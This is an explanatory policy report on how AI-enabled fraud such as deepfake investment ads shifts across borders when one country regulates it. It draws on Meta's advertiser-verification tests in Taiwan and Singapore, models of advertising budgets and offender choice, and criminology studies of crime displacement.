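# How harms shift across borders when one jurisdiction curbs AI-enabled fraud

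## What it means for fraud to move across borders

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which criminals use artificial intelligence for part of the deception, such as a fake video of a politician speaking, a cloned voice on the telephone, or an online acquaintance whose messages come from a language model. The schemes are mostly old. Governments regulate them country by country, but the people who run them often look for victims in several countries at once. A rule that protects the residents of one country may therefore shift part of the fraud to the residents of another. If it does, a government that looks only at its own statistics will overestimate how much the rule has reduced fraud worldwide.

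An investment ad with a faked video shows how fraud can move across borders. *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* (McNamara, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a clip in which Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, tells Facebook users about a government programme that will "secure profits" for every citizen. Anyone who buys space for such a clip on Facebook or Instagram must tell Meta, which owns both, where to run it. Taiwan and Singapore require advertiser verification, an identity check that advertisers must pass before a platform runs their ads. An advertiser who has not passed the check cannot choose those two places but can still choose most others.

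Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz (2025) tested Meta's ad system with an ad for a bogus scheme that promised 10 percent a week. The system would not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, but it ran the ad in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, where more than 20,000 users saw it and over three dozen wrote to him. His ad did not feature a public figure, but an advertiser using a faked minister chooses from the same list of countries. The test does not show whether blocking the ad in Taiwan increased its audience in Brazil, since Horwitz might have targeted Brazil anyway. Meta's internal tests suggest that blocked ads run more often elsewhere, according to a Reuters investigation in Carrier Management (2025).

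### The stages of the fraud

Fraudulent material is now cheap to produce. Paul O'Brien, who heads financial crime intelligence at the Bank of Ireland, told McNamara and colleagues that a single advertiser may run more than 50 slight variations of one ad, each for a few hours, so that filters and human flaggers keep missing some. Generative models make these variations as well as the faked face and voice. At the production stage, the victim's government has almost no power over anyone involved, because nothing has yet happened on its territory. The country where the offender works could prosecute, and the country where the AI developer is based could require the developer to watch for misuse, though that does little about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing control.

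The offender then has to reach people, and the victim's government has much more power over this step because the platforms that carry the ads want to do business in its market. The European Commission relied on that power on 3 December 2026, when it provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam ads, including AI-made ones that impersonate public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It named advertiser verification among the possible remedies, and it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover if it confirms the finding.

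One way offenders evade ad review is cloaking, in which the page behind an ad shows harmless content to the review system and something else to real visitors (Meta, 2026). Some cloaking depends on the visitor's country. *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, a Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy study of scam ads aimed at Canadians, found several sites that served fake news pages only to Canadian internet addresses and innocuous pages to everyone else, so an investigator in France would have found nothing wrong. Platforms also supply some of the AI at this stage. Meta's ad tool offered Horwitz ten variants of his ad, with AI-generated people and the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", which he declined.

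Persuading the victim is the slowest part of the fraud. In the scheme that McNamara and colleagues trace across Europe, a viewer who clicks leaves a name and phone number. A "financial adviser" then calls and asks for a first deposit of perhaps €250. The victim watches invented profits grow on a fake trading screen, pays in more, and learns the truth when trying to withdraw the money. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), AI lets scammers run thousands of conversations at once, each of which looks different to the recipient.

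Scammers can also use AI to fake an entire meeting. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a fraud that began with a WhatsApp message in the name of the Secretary to the Cabinet. The victim joined a Zoom call on the situation in the Strait of Hormuz, apparently with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, the president and several foreign officials. A deepfake of Wong ended the meeting by acknowledging the victim's attendance. The police noticed that lips and speech did not match and that all the sound came through one account, which suggests that the scammers played recordings rather than imitating the officials live. After the fake meeting had made the story credible, a scammer posing as a lawyer contacted the victim and asked for the money.

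The country where the callers work is best placed to interrupt this stage. The victim's country can also prosecute, but slowly. In July 2025, a court in Bamberg began trying two men accused of defrauding German investors from a call centre in Bulgaria, in a case that dates from 2018.

The money moves last, and AI seems to matter least at this step. Criminals do use cloned voices to pose as a company's boss and order wire transfers, but American businesses reported just over $30 million of losses in 2025 to email and voice impersonation involving AI, which is 1% of what they lost to this type of fraud. The government that supervises the victim's bank can require it to delay or refuse a suspicious transfer, and the government that supervises the receiving bank can have the account frozen. Both governments have much less control once the victim has bought cryptocurrency, which was involved in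 $7.2 billion of the $8.6 billion in investment fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

### Four places, which can move separately

A fraud can be located in at least four places: where the offender works, where the platform is based, where the victim lives and where the bank holds the account. These are seldom all in the same country. The security company Group-IB investigated a scheme that used the likenesses of Singapore's leaders to draw residents to a currency-trading platform that was registered in Mauritius and held an official investment licence. The ads ran on Google, an American company, and appeared only to Singapore internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Singapore Officials Impersonated in Sophisticated Investment Scam*. The organisers may have been outside all three countries.

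Researchers often cannot tell where an offender is. In the Canadian study, nearly 40% of advertisers gave no location and none gave Canada, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns that Meta does not check the locations advertisers enter. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) proposed a broader notion of place, the "cyberplace", which combines a location with a state and a function. On that view, a poorly policed ad system is a place in the criminologist's sense, like an unlit car park, and it can be in many countries at once.

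The distinction between where offenders work and where victims live matters because a measure can change one without changing the other. Advertiser verification in Taiwan changes who sees the ads but doesn't move the offenders. A police raid makes offenders move, perhaps across a border, but they may go on calling the same victims. In that case, a map of offenders would show a lot of movement, while a map of losses wouldn't change. Since victims bear the financial harm, the natural place to count it is the country where they live.

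### Displacement, adaptation and diffusion of benefits

Criminologists use the term displacement for a crime or harm that moves to another place, target, method or time because of a measure against it. Displacement to another country matters most here, and it occurs only when the measure causes the move. Meta has taken legal action against a firm in Shenzhen that used celebrity ads to lure people in the United States and Japan, among other countries, into so-called investment groups. A firm like that was abroad and in several markets from the beginning, so its presence in Japan is not evidence that an American measure drove it there.

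Adaptation is a change of method that lets an offender commit the same crime in the same place despite a measure. In September 2025, Singapore's authorities ordered Meta to act against Facebook scams that impersonated a list of key office holders. Such scams fell, but the scammers began impersonating people the order did not cover, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026), a second and wider order issued the following January. The victims were still in Singapore. Moving to another platform within the same country is also adaptation. After Google began to verify financial advertisers in Ireland, O'Brien said, "those ads have moved over to Meta". He is well placed to see such a shift, but his bank was lobbying at the time for a law that would make all large platforms verify these advertisers, so his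 claim needs to be checked against data.

An offender who can get round a rule by adapting, for example by swapping one faked face for another, has no need to look for victims abroad. Little displacement may therefore mean that a measure has made offenders give up fraud, or that it has hardly hindered them.

A measure against fraud can also reduce harm outside the area it covers, an effect called diffusion of benefits. This is plausible wherever one group targets many markets. The security company Bitdefender found 310 scam campaigns on Meta's platforms in February and early March 2026, spread over at least 25 countries and more than 15 languages, and described them as coordinated. If one government stopped the organisers of such campaigns, people in the other countries would benefit even if their own governments had contributed nothing.

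### The leakage rate

A single number can express all this. The leakage rate, a term that has its counterpart in the "carbon leakage" of climate policy, is

**leakage rate = rise in harm abroad caused by the measure ÷ fall in harm at home caused by the measure**

and the worldwide gain is the fall at home multiplied by (1 − leakage rate). Suppose a country introduces advertiser verification, and because of it losses to fraud fall by 100 at home and rise by 35 in the rest of the world. The leakage rate is 35% and the net gain is 65. At 100% the measure has only relocated the harm, and above 100% it has made matters worse overall. If losses abroad had fallen by 20 instead, the rate would be −20% and the net gain 120: diffusion of benefits is simply negative leakage.

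The leakage rate is the rise in fraud losses abroad that a measure causes, divided by the fall it causes at home. Both figures have to be estimated, because nobody can observe what losses would have been without the measure. Suppose losses at home fell from 400 to 330 but would otherwise have grown to 430. The measure then reduced losses by 100, not 70. If losses abroad rose by 60 over the same period, and 25 of that would have happened anyway, only 35 is leakage. The leakage rate is therefore 35%, but the raw changes would give 60 ÷ 70, or 86%, and make the measure look nearly pointless. Leakage can also be hard to detect when it is spread across many countries. Across two dozen countries, a rise of 35 averages about 1.5 each, far too small to stand out in national fraud statistics that move by more than that every year for other reasons.

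### What to count

The rate also depends on the unit. In the invented example, suppose the amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the 100 that the country saved represents ten residents who would each have lost $10,000. The offenders spend their advertising budget in a poorer country instead, where views are cheaper and the same money buys twice as many. (Meta's tools showed Horwitz lower expected prices for engagement in India and Brazil.) They find ten new victims, who have less money and lose $3,500 each. A year's income is $50,000 in the first country and $5,000 in the second.

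| Unit of harm | Fall at home | Rise abroad | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad views | 1 million | 2 million | 200% |
| Victims | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Money lost | $100,000 | $35,000 | 35% |
| Years of income lost | 2 | 7 | 350% |

All four rates describe the same event. Ad views are the easiest to count, at least for a platform, but they are the least direct measure of harm. The number of ads depends on what counts as one, since Bitdefender's 310 campaigns made up more than 26,000 ad sightings. Counts of victims give a lost €250 deposit the same weight as a lost pension, and American complaints show how far such counts can diverge from the money lost. In 2025 the FBI received 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing (messages that pose as a trusted sender), with losses averaging about $1,100, and 72,984 complaints of investment fraud, with losses averaging about $118,500. A countermeasure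 that turned some investment fraud into phishing and spoofing would look bad if judged by the number of victims but excellent if judged by dollars lost.

Money is the usual choice, but it is biased too, as the last row of the table shows. Economists generally assume that a dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them. A common version of this assumption makes a dollar's value inversely proportional to income, so a dollar lost in the poorer country of the example counts ten times as much as one lost in the richer. At a leakage rate of 35%, the measure stops being a net gain once the weight on losses in the poorer country passes about 2.9 (1 ÷ 0.35). Average incomes probably exaggerate the contrast, since fraudsters look for people with savings, who are better off than their neighbours. Still, a modest leakage rate in dollars is only weak evidence of a net gain if the losses have moved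 from Taipei or Dublin to somewhere much poorer.

Victims' financial losses do not include all the harm that fraud causes. Organised groups run online fraud from guarded sites called scam compounds. The International Organization for Migration estimates that about 300,000 people are held in these compounds, mostly in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar (Shelton, 2026, *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing*). When a compound moves across a border, the abuse of its workers moves too, whether or not victims' losses change.

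### How large the problem is, and how much of it is AI

The same UN agency cited a figure of $114 billion for losses to scam centres in 2025 across East Asia, Australia and New Zealand. In the United States, people reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI for that year, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that total and other internet crime for the rest. The two totals cannot sensibly be added together, because the American one includes only losses that victims reported, while the $114 billion figure covers one kind of offender in one region.

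Very little of this money can be reliably linked to AI. The FBI attached an "AI related" label to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. For investment fraud the share was 7.3%, or $632 million out of $8.6 billion. The FBI takes the small share as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, and someone who spent three months chatting with a language model may indeed never find out. But the label can also include fraud that did not use AI, because it covers complaints that contain AI-related information. One of the faked ads in Ireland, for example, sold a product called "Quantum AI". A complaint about losing money to "an AI trading platform" might get the label whether or not a model had any part in the deception.

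The FBI's tables for older victims have no AI figures before 2025, so they cannot show a trend. We cannot calculate a leakage rate specifically for AI-enabled fraud from the American data with only one year of labelled complaints, and most evidence on displacement has to come from online fraud in general.

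## What models of offenders and advertising markets predict

Fraud can move abroad because an offender finds one market less profitable and decides to work in another. It can also move without any decision by the offender, when an advertising system shifts spending blocked in one country to ads in others. Simple models of both mechanisms indicate when the leakage rate should be high, low or negative.

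### Offenders who choose between countries

Economists usually assume that offenders weigh what they expect to gain from a crime against its costs and risks. Ife and colleagues describe the same assumption as the premise of situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to prevent crimes by changing the offender's surroundings. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, wrote it down for car thieves. A thief steals another car if

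**payoff × (1 − P) − J × P ≥ cost of stealing one more car**

where P is the probability of failure and J is what the thief loses by going to jail. The cost on the right rises with the number of cars stolen, because thieves take the easiest ones first.

The equivalent for fraud is the expected return to an hour's work in a given country, which is the success rate times the takings per victim, less costs and expected punishment. This return falls as offenders put more hours into one country, because they approach the most promising people first. They earn the most overall when the last hour worked in each country brings the same return. If a rule lowers the success rate in one country, they gain by moving hours to the others until these returns are equal again.

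A hypothetical call centre has 12 callers and targets two countries, A and B. In each country, the first caller takes $1,000 a week from victims, the second takes $900, and each further caller takes $100 less than the one before. The example leaves out other costs and the risk of punishment. The organiser assigns six callers to each country, where the sixth brings in $500. Country A then makes its banks delay suspicious transfers, which cuts every caller's takings there by $400. The most profitable split is now four callers in A and eight in B, with the last caller in each bringing in $300. Losses in A fall from $4,500 to $1,800 and losses in B rise by $700, so the leakage rate is 26%.

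The rate is that low even though nobody has given up fraud, because the rule also protects the people whom the four remaining callers still call, and the two who switched to B have to work through its less promising leads. Leakage falls further if callers can earn money in other ways and quit fraud once it pays less than those alternatives.

| Weekly earnings outside fraud | Callers who leave A | Callers who join B | Fall in A | Rise in B | Leakage rate |
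|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 2 | 2 | $2,700 | $700 | 26% |
| $350 | 3 | 1 | $3,000 | $400 | 13% |
| $450 | 4 | 0 | $3,400 | $0 | 0% |

The last row shows that harm moves only if the rule in A frees something that was in short supply, such as trained callers, bank accounts that can receive the money, or the organiser's own time. An organiser who can hire any number of callers at $450 a week already has as many in B as are worth paying for, and the rule doesn't make a seventh caller there any more profitable.

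Decreuse, Mongrain and van Ypersele, in *Crime, wealth, and protection*, assume the opposite, that the number of criminals is fixed. The criminals in their model choose which neighbourhood to enter and how much to spend on comparing potential victims, but they don't give up crime, so any who leave one place move to another. This assumption probably fits scam compounds better than it fits freelance fraudsters, since trafficked workers cannot quit when returns fall.

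### Ad systems that move the money themselves

An advertiser on Meta divides a campaign into "ad sets", each with its own audience, which can be a single country. According to Meta's developer guide, *Advantage Campaign Budget*, one budget can cover all the ad sets in a campaign, and Meta's software distributes the money among them in real time based on where it finds the best opportunities for results. Shared budgets are now on by default, according to Jon Loomer's guide for advertisers, *Advantage+ Campaign Creation*. Other networks work similarly. Unity, for example, lets advertisers set one daily budget for a group of countries and distributes it automatically by performance.

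A national rule removes one country from a campaign's targets but doesn't reduce the campaign's budget. In Thailand, for example, Meta requires advertisers that meet its risk criteria to verify who pays for their ads and who benefits from them. The requirement extends to global campaigns that reach Thai users, but an advertiser who fails to verify loses only the ability to deliver ads in Thailand, according to Meta's notice to developers, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025). The money meant for Thailand can then go to the campaign's other countries, as money meant for Taiwan did in the Meta tests that Carrier Management reported.

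Suppose a scammer has a $900 budget, which the system splits equally among three countries. Victims in the first country lose $5 for every dollar spent on ads there, and victims in the other two lose $3. The first country blocks the ads. Its losses fall by $1,500 (300 × 5), and the system spends the $300 in the other two countries, where losses rise by $900 (300 × 3). The leakage rate is 900 ÷ 1,500, or 60%, and worldwide losses fall by $600. In general,

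**leakage rate = share of the blocked money spent abroad × (loss per extra ad dollar abroad ÷ loss per ad dollar at home)**

Leakage is near zero if the money stays unspent or if few people abroad fall for the ads. It is partial if the money moves abroad but causes less harm there. It exceeds 100% if the money causes enough extra harm abroad to outweigh the harm avoided by any money left unspent. The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

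| Change to the example | Change in losses abroad | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$900 | 60% |
| Separate budgets, with 20% shared | +$180 | 12% |
| Ads abroad cost 50% more | +$600 | 40% |
| Only the first country was a target, and entering another doesn't pay | $0 | 0% |
| Victims abroad lose $6 per ad dollar | +$1,800 | 120% |
| The scammer quits | −$1,800 | −120% |

The budget setting alone makes a large difference to how much of the blocked money moves. If the advertiser gives each ad set its own budget, normally no more than 20% of that budget, or $60 of the blocked $300, can move to the others, according to Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing*. Meta allows an exception when an ad set can't spend its allocation, for instance because its audience is too small, and an ad set for a blocked country might qualify. Advertisers can also cap spending in each country or set a minimum return,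 either of which may leave some of the blocked money unspent.

Higher ad prices reduce leakage because each dollar reaches fewer people. If prices are 50% higher, a dollar spent on scam ads in the other two countries causes $2 of losses instead of $3. A single scammer with $300 has no noticeable effect on prices, but a rule that blocks thousands of scammers at once could raise prices elsewhere, since advertisers bid against one another for space. Some of the displaced ads would then replace other scammers' ads.

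Language barriers matter mainly when a campaign targeted only one country, since a campaign already running in all three presumably has ads in the right languages. With only one target, the ad system can't shift the $300 to another country, so the scammer has to decide whether to enter a new one. An untranslated ad might lose money, bringing in only 60 cents per dollar spent. To earn the full $3, the scammer needs translated ads, a local version of the fake trading site, callers who speak the language and bank accounts that victims will trust.

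The $300 would then bring in $900, a profit of $600 before these set-up costs. If set-up costs $400, the scammer enters and the leakage rate is 60%, but if it costs $700, the scammer stays out and the rate is zero. A scammer with a bigger budget would still enter, because at a profit of $2 per ad dollar, any budget above $350 earns more than the $700 set-up cost. Fixed costs therefore deter small scammers more than large ones, and a rule that affects both will produce partial leakage overall.

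Leakage above 100% in money is hard to reconcile with scammers who already maximise profit. If an ad dollar brought in $6 abroad and $5 at home, they would have moved it abroad before any rule made them. But they may have avoided the more lucrative country because its police posed a greater risk to them. Their ads may also have been optimised for the wrong outcome, since Meta lets advertisers optimise for link clicks, which are only loosely related to how much victims lose. And a scammer who has paid to enter a new country may keep expanding there until the extra income exceeds what the rule took away at home.

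Negative leakage can arise when a scam has costs that all its markets share, because a rule in one country can then make the whole operation unprofitable. The three-country campaign spends $900 on ads and takes $3,300 from victims before the rule and $2,700 after it. Suppose the callers, the software and the organiser's time cost another $2,000. The campaign then makes $400 before the rule and loses $200 after it. If the scammer gives up, people in the other two countries keep the $1,800 they would have lost, and worldwide losses fall by the full $3,300.

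### Visible and hidden protection

Economists studied the same problem in locks, guards and car alarms before online advertising existed. Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, argued that a single potential victim's reasons to prevent crime differ from those of victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, explained why. Iron bars on a window may send a burglar to another house, which Shavell calls diversion. They may also leave a burglar who breaks in anyway less time to steal. If many households fit bars, burglary becomes less rewarding and there is less of it, which is deterrence. A safe causes no diversion, because burglars cannot see from the street which houses have one.

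Economists have used Lojack, a small radio transmitter that police can activate after a car is stolen, to compare visible and hidden protection with the same device. In the United States, cars carried no sign of it, so a thief had to treat any car as possibly protected. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that after Lojack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state, with no appreciable change in other crimes. Three trackers installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year, according to NBER's research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). The owners who paid for the trackers received less than 10% of the total benefit.

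In Mexico, Ford fitted Lojack to every new car of certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated that the risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 thefts a year, while thefts of the same models in other states rose by 22 a year, a leakage rate of 18%. The increase was concentrated in states less than 320 kilometres away. Thieves didn't seem to switch to other models, probably because their buyers wanted parts for particular cars.

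The 18% leakage estimate is uncertain. Gonzalez-Navarro also estimated that thefts of other models rose by 42 a year in the states without Lojack, but the standard error was 49, so the increase can't be distinguished from zero. If it was real and due to the trackers, leakage was 54%. The 2008 version of the study concluded that almost all the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states. The comparison with the United States still supports the prediction that thieves go elsewhere more readily when they can see what is protected.

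Visible protection does not always displace crime. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded every Jewish institution around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found far fewer car thefts close to the guards and no appreciable change farther away. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) reports that a later reanalysis found some signs of displacement but had too little data for a firm conclusion. It also studies Italian banks, and finds that hiring a guard cut the risk of robbery by 35 to 40%. Over half of the prevented robberies moved to nearby banks without guards, and none moved to banks with guards.

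Advertiser verification in a few countries resembles the bars and the bank guards, because the ad system shows scammers which countries are closed to them. Extra bank checks on secretly selected transfers are more like the safe, as are police officers posing as victims. Scammers can't tell whom these measures protect, so they can't avoid those people.

But even if scammers can't detect a measure in any individual case, they can see its effect on their average earnings in a country. A scammer whose earnings fall in Ireland can move to Portugal without knowing why they fell. To work like the hidden tracker, a measure would have to cover many countries at once, so that no market was reliably safer for scammers than another. Police decoys could do this, since one team can pose as victims from a dozen countries.

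### Why governments overvalue measures that displace harm

A government that counts only its own victims is in the position of Shavell's single household. The household chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimise

**p × s(x) + x**

where p is the chance that a thief enters and s(x) is what the thief takes. A visible precaution lowers the household's own p partly by raising the neighbours', but their losses don't appear in the sum. Neither does the benefit to neighbours when a precaution makes theft less rewarding for everyone. Shavell concludes that households acting alone may buy either too much visible protection or too little, depending on whether diversion or deterrence is the larger effect.

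Both errors can occur with fraud. Suppose verification in the ad example costs $1,000 and reduces domestic losses by $1,500, for a net gain of $500 at home. It also adds $900 of losses abroad, so the world is $400 worse off. For the same $1,000, the government could instead help to arrest the organisers, which would reduce losses by $900 at home and $900 abroad. The world would gain $800, but the net result at home would be a loss of $100. A government that counts only domestic losses would therefore choose verification and reject the arrests.

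This doesn't mean that governments should avoid visible measures, because a rule that displaces a lot of harm when one country adopts it may displace very little once most countries have it. In Maheshri and Mastrobuoni's model of banks, a guard becomes more valuable to a bank as more of its neighbours hire one, because robbers concentrate on the unguarded banks. Similar banks can therefore end up all with guards or all without. Verification could spread among countries in the same way, as each new rule makes the unprotected markets more attractive to scammers.

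### How AI changes the cost of switching countries

Japan is the best-known case of a language barrier that AI may have removed. Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint said phishing in Japanese was rare for years because few hackers could write it convincingly. Now that language models can supply both the words and the etiquette, he told The Record (*Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*), "that barrier that Japan used to have is no longer." The Sun (2025) reported that Proofpoint analysed 240 million scam emails from May 2025 and found that 81.4% were aimed at Japanese speakers.

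AI doesn't fully explain the surge, which began around February 2022, according to the same report, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Most of the emails aimed at Japan came from one Chinese-language crime tool, according to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025). Criminals can rent such tools ready-made, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026), an analysis of a dozen Chinese-language phishing services, found that they make it easier for newcomers to start. Proofpoint also sells protection against phishing. Even if AI did open Japan to scammers, these figures give no evidence that a crackdown elsewhere sent them there.

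The evidence that AI makes the scam material itself cheap is stronger. A phishing email tailored to its recipient costs $0.002 to $0.004 to generate, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026). *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages that people posted on Reddit, found that over 95% were similar in content to other messages in the collection but had different sentence structure. A language model can easily reword or translate a familiar story. The study also cites evidence that ready-made scam kits had reached victims in at least 121 countries by 2025.

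AI can also take over much of the conversation with victims. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, which build a false relationship with the victim before proposing an investment. They found that these operations already use language models widely, and judged that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that would be easy to automate. An organiser who once had to recruit Japanese or German speakers may soon only need to tell a model which language to use.

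The effect on leakage can only be inferred, because none of these studies measured whether scammers changed countries after a new rule. In the ad example, a scammer with a $300 budget stayed out of a new country when set-up costs were $700. If AI cuts those costs to $100, entry becomes profitable and the leakage rate rises from zero to 60%. AI may also lower the costs that a scam's markets share. Fewer scammers would then quit after losing one country, so negative leakage would become less common.

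Under the call-centre model, leakage could instead fall as AI improves. Harm moves when a rule frees scarce labour to work elsewhere, and AI makes that labour less scarce. A scammer who can run any number of conversations in any language has no reason to wait for Taiwan to curb fraud before trying Brazil. Leakage would fall only because scammers were already working in every country where fraud is profitable, so total losses would be higher even though each national rule displaced less.

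AI does much less to lower some of the other barriers to entering a country, such as paying for ads and finding bank accounts that can receive victims' money. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a study of how language models change the economics of hacking, notes that the cost of a given level of model performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years, while human labour does not get cheaper. As language becomes less of a barrier, access to payments should have more influence on where scammers go. Fraud displaced from Taiwan would then be less likely to move to other Chinese-speaking places and more likely to go wherever scammers can most easily collect the money.

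## Meta's tests of advertiser verification in Taiwan and Singapore

When Taiwan and Singapore began to require advertiser verification, Meta tested how the rules affected its ads and revenue. Meta has not published the tests, but Reuters reported on them in November and December 2025, using internal documents in which staff described them. Scam ads fell in both places, but Meta's ad system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. This is unusually direct evidence that a national rule can move fraud abroad, though it does not show how much harm moved.

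### How Taiwan came to verify every advertiser

Taiwan first targeted investment ads. In spring 2023 its financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission, reported 1,615 suspicious ads to Meta in about six weeks, and Meta removed 83% of them, according to the Taipei Times. A 2023 law required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products and to remove fraudulent investment ads within 24 hours of a police notice. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that October that the fine was NT$120,000 (about $4,000) per violation and five times that after the fifth.

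Meta told the regulators that it needed more time. They agreed but were still dissatisfied months later, and in 2024 they demanded that the large platforms verify all advertisers. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which Taiwan enacted that summer, made this a legal duty from 1 January 2025. According to *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, the Act requires a platform to verify both the person who places an ad and the person who pays for it. The platform must also label ads that contain an AI-generated likeness of a person. If it fails to act on a scam ad within 24 hours of a notice, it may have to compensate the victims jointly with the advertiser.

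The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which enforces these duties, accepts a copy of an identity document and a second check, such as a one-time password, a matching bank account or a live video call. The Act covered Facebook, Instagram, Google, YouTube, Line and TikTok from the start, and the ministry added Threads, Meta's text-based network, in mid-2025.

Taiwan's regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. The staff's calculation is plausible, because Meta's internal figures imply that it earned about $1.9 billion a year from ads in Taiwan, and about 10,600 fines would have wiped out that income. In the worst week of 2024, government scans of several platforms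 found 77,484 suspicious financial and investment ads, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026).

The fines have been far smaller than that threat implied. In May 2025 Meta paid NT$1 million, about $34,000, for two ads that did not disclose who was behind them. It later paid NT$2.5 million after officials in Taipei reported 1,763 ads, most of which lacked the same information, according to TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster. The ministry put the total for 2025 at about $590,000 for four violations. In August 2026 it fined Meta NT$5 million in each of two cases, one over how it labelled AI-generated likenesses and the other over how it handled scam ads, according to SETN, another broadcaster. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of the ads in time. Those last fines were close to $180,000 each, but Meta had complied with the verification rule long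 before it paid any of them, so the prospect of a fine for every ad seems to have been enough to make it comply.

### What Meta measured

Before the rule, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth some $342 million a year, broke Meta's rules against false advertising or the sale of banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much of this material as advertisers who had submitted their details. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%, though Reuters gives no separate figures for Taiwan and Singapore.

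If "twice as much" refers to the volume of bad ads, stopping every unverified advertiser would have reduced that volume by 67%, which is more than the actual fall. Some of these advertisers presumably passed the check, and others may have obtained accounts that were already verified. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese advertisers, reported that buying an account was "trivially easy" and that scammers used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for them.

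A scammer may also have genuine identity documents. Meta found that an advertising company in Tainan, Taiwan, was publishing large numbers of ads that impersonated investment experts, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). Prosecutors later broke up the group behind it. An identity check might not have kept such a firm off Facebook, but it would have made the firm easier to find.

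The ads that verification blocked continued to run in the advertisers' other target countries, as the shared-budget model predicts. An advertiser who fails to provide identification in Taiwan has not necessarily broken any rule in Brazil. According to Reuters, Meta bans advertisers only when its systems are at least 95% certain that they are committing fraud, so a suspicious ad can lose its Taiwanese audience and still be allowed everywhere else.

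Revenue from the ads blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", a Meta employee wrote in March 2025, adding, "This would go for harm as well." Meta had observed the shift in revenue in its accounts, but the shift in harm was a prediction, because Meta usually cannot see what someone in Brazil, for example, transfers to a fake broker after seeing an ad. The prediction was reasonable, since the same ads were reaching more people in the other countries.

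Horwitz could not run his November 2025 test ads in Taiwan or Singapore, even though he had rented accounts, for $30 or less each, through resellers linked to Meta's large Chinese advertising partners. Ads from such partners get extra protection because a person must review any ad that Meta's software flags before Meta removes it. In the countries where he could advertise, his first ads went live within 20 minutes. The national block therefore seems to stop unverified advertisers even when they have bought privileged access, which makes it more likely that they will spend money meant for Taiwan elsewhere.

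### Why the tests do not give a leakage rate

Reuters reports that Meta recouped "much" of the lost revenue from other markets. That corresponds to one term of the leakage formula, the share of blocked money that advertisers spend abroad, but Reuters gives no number for it and no information on the other term, how much harm an ad dollar does abroad compared with at home. Meta's documents, as Reuters describes them, are compatible with a leakage rate of 70%, if 70% of the money moved and did equal harm abroad, or 35%, if the same money did half as much harm per dollar there.

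Revenue is also an imperfect measure of fraud, because verification blocks honest advertisers who haven't completed the check. A bakery in Taichung that never submits its documents will not start advertising in São Paulo, so Meta probably loses that revenue. Scammers are more likely to target several countries, so the share of scam spending that moved to other countries may have been higher than the share of all blocked spending that did.

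The tests measured an immediate effect, and the long-run effect could be larger or smaller. Scammers shut out of Taiwan may eventually give up, or they may translate their material and target new countries. They may also learn to pass the check and return to Taiwan, which would shrink both the fall there and the rise abroad. Reuters does not report how long the tests ran, how many advertisers they included or which countries received the ads.

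Foreign fraud statistics could not fill the gap, because the amounts are too small to stand out in them. If verification removed 29% of Meta's $342 million of rule-breaking ads in Taiwan, and all of that money moved abroad, about $99 million a year would be displaced. That is 0.6% of the roughly $16 billion that Meta had projected it would earn worldwide in 2024 from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta calls the $16 billion estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", but even if the true figure were half as large, the increase would be only about 1.2%.

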